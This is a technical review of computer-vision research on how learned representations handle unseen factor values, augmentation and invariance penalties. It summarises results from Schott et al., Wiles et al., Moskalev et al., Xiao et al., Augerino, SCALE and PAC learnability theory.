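Suppose that objects come in eight sizes, $s = 1$ to $8$, and two equally common shapes, coded $q = 1$ and $q = -1$. Training covers sizes 1 to 6, and the test uses sizes 7 and 8. Two linear probes, one for size and one for shape, are fitted on the training images and then kept fixed. The usual score for the size probe is

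$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the factor over the whole dataset, here 5.25. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an error as large as the variance scores 0. The score can be negative. The table compares three possible representations.

| Representation | Predictions for sizes 7 and 8 | $R^2$ for size | Shape errors |
|---|---|---|---|
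| $q$ alone | 3.5 and 3.5 | −2.10 | 0% |
| $q$ and $\min(s, 6)$ | 6 and 6 | 0.52 | 0% |
| $q - 2\max(s-6, 0)$ and $s$ | 7 and 8 | 1 | 50% |

The representation that contains only $q$ is perfectly invariant to size, so the size probe can do no better than guess the training mean. Adding $\min(s, 6)$ lets the probe predict the trained sizes, but all larger objects are encoded as size 6. Neither representation causes any shape errors.

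In the bottom row, the size probe extrapolates perfectly but the shape probe fails. At size 7 the shape coordinate is −1 for $q = 1$ and −3 for $q = -1$, so the fixed probe assigns every object the same shape. A refitted probe would make no errors, because $q$ is still a linear function of the two coordinates. Poor extrapolation in a prediction test therefore does not prove that a classifier would fail under the same shift.

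### Four datasets and four splits

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models on the prediction task to test whether networks learn the mechanism behind a set of images. If a process $g$ turns factors $y$ into an image $x = g(y)$, a network that has learned to invert $g$ should recover the factors of any image, including images whose factor values were missing from training.

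Schott and colleagues used four datasets, each containing every combination of its factors. dSprites has 737,280 small black-and-white images of a square, ellipse or heart, which vary in size, orientation and position. Shapes3D has 480,000 renderings of an object in a room, with varying colours, object size and camera angle. MPI3D has 1,036,800 photographs of objects on a robotic finger, whose position the experimenters could set exactly. CelebGlow has 216,000 faces, which Schott and colleagues produced with a generative network, varying the smile, the age and how blond the hair was.

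They divided each dataset in four ways, with about 30% of the images for training each time:

| Split | Training images |
|---|---|
| Random | A random sample |
| Composition | Every value of every factor, but only some combinations |
| Interpolation | Certain values within the range are missing |
| Extrapolation | The highest values are missing |

The extrapolation split on MPI3D withholds the top four of 40 positions on each axis, one of six object colours, one of three camera heights and one of three background colours. Each restriction alone excludes at most a third of the images, but only $0.9^2 \times \frac56 \times \frac23 \times \frac23 = 30\%$ of the images have none of the withheld values. The composition split on MPI3D restricts only position. Its training images have the object at one of the six lowest positions on at least one axis, and its test images have it higher on both.

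The 17 types of model fall into three groups. Four learn a ten-number representation with few or no labels, and a small network then predicts the factors from the frozen representation. One of these, PCL, uses a contrastive loss, though its purpose is to separate the factors rather than discard some of them. Ten models, including ordinary convolutional networks, ResNets and networks with built-in rotation equivariance, learn to predict the factors directly from labelled images. The remaining three start from networks pretrained on ImageNet and adjust all the weights during training. Adjusting only the last layer, which amounts to a linear probe, consistently gave worse results.

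### Scores on each split

The table gives the median $R^2$ of the 17 models, in per cent, and the best extrapolation score.

| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Best at extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 86.7 | 33.0 | 81.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 46.2 | 67.8 |
| CelebGlow | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.8 | 49.1 | 66.4 |
| MPI3D | 98.6 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 54.1 |

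Extrapolation failed on all four datasets, while the other two systematic splits gave mixed results. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easy because its floor, walls and object are always in much the same place, so a network can read their colours from fixed pixels. In MPI3D, the network has to find the robotic finger before it can determine the object's colour. In dSprites, a square's orientation is ambiguous because the square looks the same after a quarter turn. Limiting orientations to less than 90° raised most random-split scores to nearly 100%, but scores on the systematic splits were still much lower.

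Individual results on MPI3D show how little the type of model helped:

| Model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | 95.8 | 10.7 | 21.8 | −4.1 |
| Small convolutional network | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Rotation-equivariant, larger version | 99.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| ResNet50 | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

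Pretraining helped the ResNet50 extrapolate much better, but only on photographs. On a rendered version of MPI3D, the network scored 11.2% with pretraining and 14.9% without, a difference well within the noise.

The MPI3D test is arguably unfair on colour. The numbers that stand for the colours follow no obvious order, so even a network that had learned everything about the images could not know which number belongs to an unseen colour. This objection does not apply to position.

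### Where the errors fall

To locate the errors, Schott and colleagues also tested images with exactly one factor outside its trained values. The models predicted that factor much worse than on the random split, but predicted the other factors about as well, with more variation between models. For example, if an object was larger than any in training, a network would usually misjudge its size but still get its position right. Schott and colleagues therefore call the models "fairly modular".

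The models tended to err in the same direction. For each withheld value, Schott and colleagues divided the prediction's distance from the training mean by the true value's distance from that mean. The ratio was mostly between 0 and 1, which they interpret as regression towards the mean. On every dataset except CelebGlow, different models' predictions correlated positively with one another (at least 0.57) and negatively with the true values (−0.48 or lower).

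For a rough comparison, suppose that a network predicts every trained value perfectly and that the published score is a plain average over all factors. On Shapes3D, it would score 23% if it predicted the training mean for every withheld value, and 92% if it predicted the nearest trained value. The median of 46% lies between the two. On MPI3D, the corresponding scores are 31% and 78%, and the median of 9% is below both, so guessing the mean cannot explain it. Either many predictions fell on the wrong side of the mean, which the distance ratio would not show, or predictions of the other factors also got worse. About two in five of these test images have more than one factor outside its trained values, and the modularity finding covers only images with one such factor.

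Schott and colleagues conclude that none of the models learned the underlying mechanism and that all relied on strategies that do not generalise well. They also checked whether the failures came from the small network that takes the frozen representations as input. When they gave this network the true factors instead, sometimes with their signs reversed, it scored above 99% on every split they tested. It can therefore extrapolate when a representation contains the factors in this simple form, so the representations are the more likely cause of failure. The check does not cover representations that vary nonlinearly with the factor.

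### When augmentation matches the withheld attribute

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studied the other task, in which a classifier has to ignore the attribute that changes. It compared 19 methods on six datasets. In its "unseen data shift", the training set lacks some values of an attribute, while the test set contains all of them equally often. For instance, networks learned to name shapes shown in only two of MPI3D's six object colours, or to recognise toys seen from only four of 18 camera directions.

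Two further shifts keep the values in the training set but skew their frequencies. Under "low-data drift", some values are rare. Under "spurious correlation", the attribute almost always appears with one label, as when nearly all hearts are red.

Pretraining on ImageNet and standard ImageNet augmentation (random crops and colour changes) both ranked consistently near the top under the unseen data shift. Augmentation helped most when it imitated the attribute that varied. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where the withheld attribute was the object's colour, probably because they produce some of the missing colours during training.

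This match can be hard to judge in advance. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, the classifier must detect tumours in images from hospitals absent from training. Augmenting the training images with colour changes reduced accuracy, even though differences in staining between hospitals would seem to make such changes useful. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a network wastes capacity on augmentations that do not resemble the real variation. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt performance on MPI3D.

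When suitable transformations are hard to write by hand, a second network can learn from examples how to change the attribute. This worked better than the other methods under spurious correlation, and it remained useful on small training sets, where hand-written augmentations did poorly. It helped less than pretraining when attribute values were rare or missing.

The choice of label also matters. On dSprites, the methods' scores differed when they classified shapes in an unseen colour, but all of them scored almost perfectly when they classified colours on an unseen shape.

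### Translation learned from many shapes

Perin and Deny's theory of unseen poses gives little reason to expect more examples of other objects to help. Dulberg and Cohen (2020), in *Learning Canonical Transformations*, describe a case where variety was enough, for a transformation that suits the architecture. They trained a small convolutional network to shift its input image two pixels to the right. The training images were random polygons with a radius of at most 7 pixels on a 64 × 64 grid, and the number of different polygons ranged from 100 to unlimited.

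The test used hollow shapes with radii up to 50 pixels on a 512 × 512 grid. With unlimited training shapes, the network moved these much larger objects almost perfectly, including at positions it had never seen. The shapes stayed intact even after 50 passes through the network, each using the previous output as input.

With fewer shapes, it helped to apply the network several times in a row during training and compare the final output with the correct image. A network trained on 500 shapes with up to nine applications had an accuracy of 0.90 after 50 steps, compared with 0.84 for one trained on 10,000 shapes with single applications.

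Rotation did not generalize as translation did. A second set of networks learned to rotate centred polygons by 7.2° but failed on very different shapes and on a larger grid. The best could repeat the rotation far more times than in training, but only on shapes like those they were trained on. Dulberg and Cohen suspect that convolution suits translation better than rotation.

Geometry supports this explanation. A two-pixel translation moves every point by the same amount, so a rule learned on small patches works anywhere on a shape of any size. A rotation of 7.2° moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by 1.3 pixels, but a point 50 pixels away by 6.3, and a network trained only on small shapes has had no examples of the larger movement. Diversity therefore seems to help when the architecture can already express the transformation as one local rule, which is also how Jansson and Lindeberg's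 scale channels handled unseen sizes.

### Diffusion transformers and frozen encoders in 2026

The extrapolation gap remains in newer architectures. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw an image that matches a given number, such as a radius. This reverses the task of predicting the number from an image, so the results are only indirect evidence about encoders. The table gives the percentage of correct images.

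| Factor | Trained range | Trained values | New values inside the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 100 | 96.8 | 51.5 |
| Position | ±18 pixels on each axis | 100 | 97.4 | 29.7 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100 | 100 | 68.0 |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | 100 | – | 52.5 |

For size, the networks succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27, which is better than repeating the nearest trained radius. A circle counts as correct if it overlaps the requested one by at least 90%, so a network that drew a radius of 20 for every larger request would pass only at 21. It would also fail at all four radii below the training range, for a total score of one in 14, or 7.1%. A version that worked on compressed images instead of pixels also scored 7.1%.

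Extrapolation to withheld rotation angles depended unusually heavily on chance, so a single training run could have suggested either success or failure. Of ten runs that differed only in their random starting point, four extrapolated to every withheld angle with an average error below 2°, and three failed badly near 0°, the angle furthest from the trained range.

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to extrapolation for any of the four factors. A larger network did better on average for position and number but slightly worse for size and rotation. Sethi and colleagues also found modularity similar to that in the prediction experiments. When one requested value was outside its training range, the others mostly stayed accurate. The exception was position, because unfamiliar positions could also make an object's size, rotation and shape inaccurate.

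*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it tests frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP. It fits a decoder on each encoder's features to predict the viewing direction. In rendered scenes with varying shapes, colours, floors and lighting, every decoder became less accurate outside the range of directions it was fitted on, and the decoder for DINOv2 lost the least accuracy.

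With scanned real objects, two diffusion transformers had errors above 90° outside the training range, no better than choosing a direction at random. When the decoder averaged features over a window of 24 pixels instead of 8, the errors of DINOv2 and CLIP fell by about 20° outside the range but changed by less than 5° inside it.

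## What stronger invariance costs and where it stops holding

On Spirograph, Foster and colleagues found that raising the penalty weight past its best value made the representations more invariant but slightly less useful. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) found a much larger drop in usefulness in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

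### Three ways to ignore a quarter turn

Moskalev and colleagues trained fully connected networks with five layers and 230,000 weights on 10,000 MNIST digits, leaving out the 9s, as Dinh and Deny did. Each network had to name a digit in any of four orientations, 90° apart. All the networks trained on randomly turned copies, and one group had no other help. The second group also had a penalty on the average of

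$$\tfrac12\,\|f(x) - f(r\cdot x)\|^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is here the vector of logits, the class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Moskalev and colleagues call this average the logit invariance error. In the third group, the first layer shared its weights across the four orientations and pooled the results, which makes the invariance exact. A second experiment replaced the rotations with three sideways shifts that wrap around the frame.

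They also computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contribute most to the predicted class. After rotating the maps back to a common orientation, they measured the cosine similarity between them. A value of 1 means the network relies on the same parts of the digit at every angle. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Transformation | Method | Accuracy (%) | Logit invariance error | Saliency similarity |
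|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Augmentation only | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | With penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Rotation | Shared weights | 94.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sideways shift | Augmentation only | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Sideways shift | With penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Sideways shift | Shared weights | 96.6 | 0 | 1.00 |

Augmentation alone gave almost the same accuracy as shared weights but far less invariance. In a plot of the last hidden layer, different orientations of one digit were far apart, though still inside the region of the correct class. Classification only requires them to be in that region, so the training loss does not push them closer together.

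An error of 98.6 corresponds to a typical distance of 14 between the logits of two orientations. Whether that is large depends on the overall size of the logits, which Moskalev and colleagues do not report. The low saliency similarity is better evidence because it does not depend on the size of the logits.

The penalty lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for rotations and 3.1 points for sideways shifts. This loss must come from how a network without shared weights satisfies the penalty, not from invariance itself, because the networks with shared weights were perfectly invariant and also the most accurate.

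### Drifting from digits to clothing

Moskalev and colleagues then tested the same networks on images that gradually changed from digits to pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset in the same format as MNIST. They interpolated linearly between the two datasets,

$$D(\beta) = (1-\beta)\,D_{\text{digits}} + \beta\,D_{\text{clothing}},$$

and applied the same rotations or sideways shifts as before. The distribution of $\alpha$ therefore stayed the same while the images changed, which is the reverse of a parameter shift. To measure invariance, they used the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities for an image and its transformed copy.

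Invariance deteriorated rapidly with augmentation alone, even when $\beta$ was small, but the penalty or shared weights kept the divergence low under heavy drift. Networks with shared weights also kept more of their original accuracy than those trained with augmentation alone, while penalised networks did so only for sideways shifts. Moskalev and colleagues suspect that the penalised rotation networks did worse because they were less accurate to begin with, as accuracy on familiar data tends to correlate with accuracy on unfamiliar data.

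A low divergence on clothing images could also mean that the network hardly responds to its input, as Kvinge and colleagues saw in untrained networks. This ambiguity doesn't apply to networks with shared weights, because their invariance is exact for every image.

Kvinge and colleagues found partial carry-over to other datasets, in contrast to the rapid loss under augmentation. They used convolutional networks and measured distances between representations, so the results need not conflict. Neither experiment tested new angles.

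### Why the penalty can dull the response to everything

Moskalev and colleagues offer a short proof for a network with a single linear layer, whose logits are $Wx$. Let the matrix $G$ carry out one transformation, and let $d = x - Gx$ be the change it makes to an image. The penalty is then $\tfrac12\|Wd\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to $W$ is $W d d^\top$. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, the weights obey

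$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -W d d^\top, \qquad W(t) = W(0)\,e^{-t\,d d^\top}.$$

The exponential multiplies the component of $W$ along $d$ by $e^{-t\|d\|^2}$ and leaves every perpendicular component unchanged. No factor exceeds 1, so

$$\sigma_{\max}(W(t)) \le \sigma_{\max}(W(0)),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value, is the most by which $W$ can stretch any input. Minimising the invariance error can't make the network more sensitive in this sense.

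Suppose an image has two pixels and a transformation swaps them. If the layer starts with weights $(3, 1)$, the penalty drives them to $(2, 2)$, and the largest singular value falls from 3.16 to 2.83. If it starts with $(2, 2)$, the penalty changes nothing. So the proof rules out an increase but does not guarantee a decrease. It also leaves out the classification loss, which could raise the singular value while the penalty lowers it.

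With many images in all four orientations, a linear layer has to give the same weight to any four pixels that quarter turns map onto one another. The images measured 36 × 36 pixels, so only 324 of the 1,296 weights for each class would remain free, and the classifier could use only the sum of each group of four pixels. With three sideways shifts instead of four orientations, 432 weights would remain free. A network with hidden layers can avoid this loss by detecting patterns in each orientation before it pools them, as the networks with shared weights do.

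Moskalev and colleagues checked whether trained networks lose sensitivity by measuring the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. This value was considerably smaller in penalised networks than in those trained with augmentation alone, for both rotations and sideways shifts. They tried three penalties: the squared distance between logits, the same distance divided by the squared length of the logits, and the KL divergence. All three reduced both sensitivity and accuracy.

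The second penalty is informative because shrinking all the logits together cannot lower it. But the Jacobian shrinks when the logits do, so its singular value may overstate how much the network's decisions have changed. A general loss of sensitivity would also make the representation change more slowly with $\alpha$. As with the gradient penalty, this slower change helps under a parameter shift only if the differences between classes don't shrink at the same rate.

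### Why Foster and colleagues saw a gain

Foster and colleagues' gradient penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR and lowered errors on Spirograph. One difference may be strength, since Moskalev and colleagues increased their penalty until saliency similarity reached at least 0.95 and report no results for a weaker setting. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Foster and colleagues also reached nearly complete invariance on Spirograph.

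The two penalties also act on different quantities. Foster and colleagues penalised changes in the direction of the representation, while InfoNCE pushed different images apart. An encoder that became less sensitive to all differences in its input would have separated images less well, which would have raised the contrastive loss. Moskalev and colleagues applied their penalty to the logits, and their classification loss encouraged separation only between classes.

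Architecture probably matters too. A brightness change alters every pixel in the same way, whereas a quarter turn moves nearly every pixel. A fully connected network has no built-in relation between neighbouring positions, so it has to learn separately what each part of a digit looks like in each orientation. Foster and colleagues used convolutional networks, mostly with colour changes, though the pen distance on Spirograph alters the curve's shape.

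Training with labels is probably not the deciding factor, since Hernández-García and colleagues also used labels and their penalty raised accuracy in a convolutional network. Small penalised networks trained on little data may be unable to satisfy both losses well. Varying the penalty weight with the same rotations in a fully connected and a convolutional network would show how much each factor contributes.

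### Information that another task needs

An encoder that becomes invariant without losing accuracy on one task may still lose information that another task needs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, trained a ResNet50 with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, then repeated the training with random rotations of 90°, 180° or 270°. The accuracy of a linear probe for the rotation angle fell from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%), and object accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.4%. Rotating both copies of an image by the same angle, so that the loss no longer rewarded ignoring the angle, raised the probe's accuracy only to 45.5%.

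Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the network several projection networks, each with its own output space. In one space, all copies of an image should match, as usual. In the space for rotation, copies should match only if they have the same angle, and copies at other angles count as different images. Another space does the same for colour. The shared encoder has to retain both colour and orientation to satisfy the losses in all these spaces.

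The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of such encoders on changed images, with a fixed linear classifier trained on ordinary photographs. The tests include ObjectNet, which varies the viewpoint, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ImageNet photographs. The texture changes come from style transfer.

| Encoder | Ordinary images | ObjectNet, 13 classes | ImageNet-C, 100 classes |
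|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 81.0 | 29.2 | 48.2 |
| With rotation | 80.2 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| With texture changes | 81.0 | 30.1 | 51.3 |
| With both | 79.4 | 33.3 | 46.5 |

Training with rotations raised the score on ObjectNet by 5.0 points and lowered it on ImageNet-C by 5.5. So whether this augmentation improves robustness depends on the shift at test time. These encoders had a separate space for rotation. The comparison does not include ordinary contrastive training with rotation alone, which could have done better or worse.

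Invariance to colour reduces accuracy when colour helps to identify the class, as it does for many birds and flowers. Xiao and colleagues took an encoder with a separate space for rotation and added one for colour. This raised accuracy from 40.0% to 44.0% on iNaturalist, which has photographs of 1,010 species, but lowered it from 80.2% to 79.2% on the 100 ImageNet classes.

In another experiment, they trained one network with spaces for colour, rotation and texture, and varied which of them the linear classifier could use:

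| Spaces available to the classifier | ImageNet, 100 classes | iNaturalist | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant space only | 78.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 |
| With colour | 79.7 | 42.9 | 47.1 |
| With rotation | 81.5 | 41.4 | 52.6 |
| With texture | 80.3 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| All | 82.2 | 45.9 | 48.0 |

Adding the texture space improved accuracy on ordinary photographs and lowered it on corrupted ones. Xiao and colleagues explain that texture is a strong cue in ImageNet, so a classifier fitted on clean images relies on it and fails when noise or blur destroys it. Keeping both invariant and sensitive features therefore doesn't protect a fixed probe, because the probe may rely on the sensitive ones. Someone who knows what will change at test time can leave out the corresponding space.

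Part of the gain comes from having several projection networks. A control network with the same augmentations and several projection networks, but without different roles for each, reached 80.8%, 43.4% and 48.3% on the three datasets. Separate spaces scored 1.4 and 2.5 points higher than this control on the first two datasets and 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-C.

### Pairs that may differ

Separate spaces preserve only the properties that someone has thought to augment. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes invariance without specifying the transformations. Its method, AdaSSL, trains on pairs of images that differ in a few underlying factors, such as two photographs of one person. It computes a vector $r$ from both images to describe how they differ. A function $t$ then uses $r$ to edit the first image's representation, $f(x)$, and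 the loss compares the result, $t(f(x), r)$, with the second image's representation, $f(x^+)$. A penalty limits the information in $r$, because $r$ could otherwise just be a copy of $f(x^+)$.

The encoder can then keep factors that vary within a pair. Zhang and colleagues used linear regression to recover the ten known factors in 3DIdent, a dataset of rendered teapots. InfoNCE with ordinary augmentations had an $R^2$ of 0.34. Most of the improvement came from training InfoNCE on pairs of different renderings instead, which raised $R^2$ to 0.82, and the best version of AdaSSL reached 0.93.

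The advantage was much smaller on photographs of celebrities. AdaSSL scored 0.601 for predicting facial attributes, where 1 is perfect, and InfoNCE with strong ordinary augmentation scored 0.597.

A test on artificial numerical data comes closer to a parameter shift. Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on correlated factors with a variance of about 1, then tested on independent factors with a variance of 5. Under the most complicated differences between pairs, the $R^2$ values were:

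| Method | Training distribution | Shifted, refitted probe | Shifted, fixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| AdaSSL | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

InfoNCE representations retained almost as much information after the shift as before, but the original probe, kept fixed, could no longer decode it. AdaSSL's performance with a fixed probe dropped much less. The uncertainty is large, since InfoNCE's fixed-probe result had a standard deviation of 0.31 over three runs. The shift also affected the factors that the probe had to predict, so the result provides little evidence about robustness to nuisance parameters.

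### Learning the parameter range from the training set

If too little invariance and too much are both harmful, training could choose the range of $\alpha$ itself. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, do this with a method called Augerino. For rotations, it draws an angle $\theta u$ with $u$ uniform on $(-1, 1)$, and adjusts the half-width $\theta$ together with the network's weights $w$ to minimise

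$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,u}\,\ell\big(f_w(R_{\theta u}\,x),\,y\big) - \lambda\theta^2,$$

where $R_{\theta u}$ rotates the image and $y$ is its label. Because the angle is a smooth function of $\theta$, the gradient of the loss also shows whether a wider range would help. The last term favours wide ranges. Without it, training would gain nothing from widening the range, since rotated copies usually make the training set harder to fit.

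One test of Augerino used images of two video-game characters, each leaning up to 45° from upright or from upside down. The label recorded both the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned to rotate the training images by up to about 45° in either direction, so the rotated copies leaned up to about 90°, twice as far as the originals. A wider range would have produced wrong labels, because a character leaning 90° lies on its side, at the boundary between two labels. A learned range can thus extend invariance beyond the angles in the data, provided the extra rotation doesn't change the label. On rotated photographs of faces, where the label was the angle itself, the network learned no invariance.

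Chatzipantazis, Pertigkiozolou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization*, learn both the range of each transformation and the probability of applying it. Their method is called SCALE. For a transformation applied with probability $\pi$ and a parameter uniform on $(-a, a)$, the regulariser includes the term

$$\pi \log\frac{A}{a},$$

where $A$ is the widest range the user permits. Doubling $a$ lowers this term by $0.69\pi$. If $L(a)$ is the training loss and $\lambda$ the weight of the regulariser, a range below the limit $A$ settles where

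$$L'(a) = \frac{\lambda\pi}{a}.$$

At that point, the extra training loss from a slightly wider range cancels the reward for widening it.

On upright MNIST digits, SCALE learned a rotation range of ±0.31 radians, or about 18°. On randomly rotated digits, it recovered the full range of rotations and reached 99.1% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for Augerino. When Chatzipantazis and colleagues tested both of their networks on digits at various angles, only the one trained on rotated digits was invariant.

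The limit is probably 18° because the training loss starts to rise once the digits lean further than they do in ordinary handwriting. Conflicting labels alone don't explain it, since a 6 has to turn much further to become a 9. Either way, the range depends only on the training images, their labels and the regulariser, so it can't account for a scanner that later delivers pages tilted by 40°. A designer who expects such pages has to supply examples or widen the range by hand.

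Chatzipantazis and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, learning the augmentations leaves the lowest achievable risk the same as in ordinary training. One condition is that some available set of transformations leaves the joint distribution of images and labels unchanged. Randomly rotated digits meet this condition for all rotations, but upright digits do not, because the data contain no upside-down digits. If test images contain angles that training images lack, some rotations would change the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover the rotations responsible for the shift.

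Learning the range did not clearly improve accuracy on unshifted photographs either. SCALE reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and 82.7% on CIFAR-100 without averaging at test time, better than Augerino's 95.7% and 79.4%. But TrivialAugment, a policy that needs no tuning, scored higher with the same set of transformations, at 97.2% and 83.1%.

### Transformed images that never occur

Augmentation may also train a system to classify images that it will never receive. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) analyses how this affects the number of labelled images a learner needs. It assumes that transformations preserve the correct label, and measures error only on natural images, such as upright cars. An upside-down car may then lie outside the support of the data, meaning it has no chance of occurring.

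Augmentation reduces the number of labelled images needed when one of the rules available to the learner is right on all natural images and all their transformed copies. The usual bound on this number grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of images that the available rules can label in every possible way. For $k$ upright images in $n$ orientations, a flexible set of rules has a VC dimension of $nk$. With augmentation over all $n$ orientations, the bound depends instead on how many separate orbits (each an image and its rotated copies) the rules can label in every possible way, which is $k$. For eight orientations, the bound falls to about an eighth, apart from logarithmic factors.

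In the other case, some rule is right on every natural image, but no available rule is also right on all the transformed copies, and augmentation can do harm. Shao and colleagues give an example with land birds photographed on land and water birds photographed on water. The transformation swaps the background, and the learner can choose between only two rules. One labels every bird on water a water bird and every bird on land a land bird, and the other does the reverse. Ordinary training needs a single labelled photograph to find the right rule. After augmentation, each bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label, so both rules are wrong on exactly half of the training images, and the learner can't tell which is better. The number of labelled photographs it needs then grows with the size of the collection.

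Shao and colleagues show that a learner in this second case has to distinguish original images from transformed ones to use its data as efficiently as possible, but standard augmentation mixes them. The example exaggerates the danger because real networks can represent far more than two rules. Most of the results for augmentation also require the transformations to form a group. Still, a small network that can't fit all the transformed copies might have a milder version of the problem, losing accuracy on ordinary images in order to fit some of the copies.

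The result is different if the transformed images do occur at test time. If half of the birds later appear on the wrong background, the rule that ordinary training found from one photograph is right only half the time, and so is the alternative rule. More data or augmentation would not help until the learner had a rule that depends on the bird.
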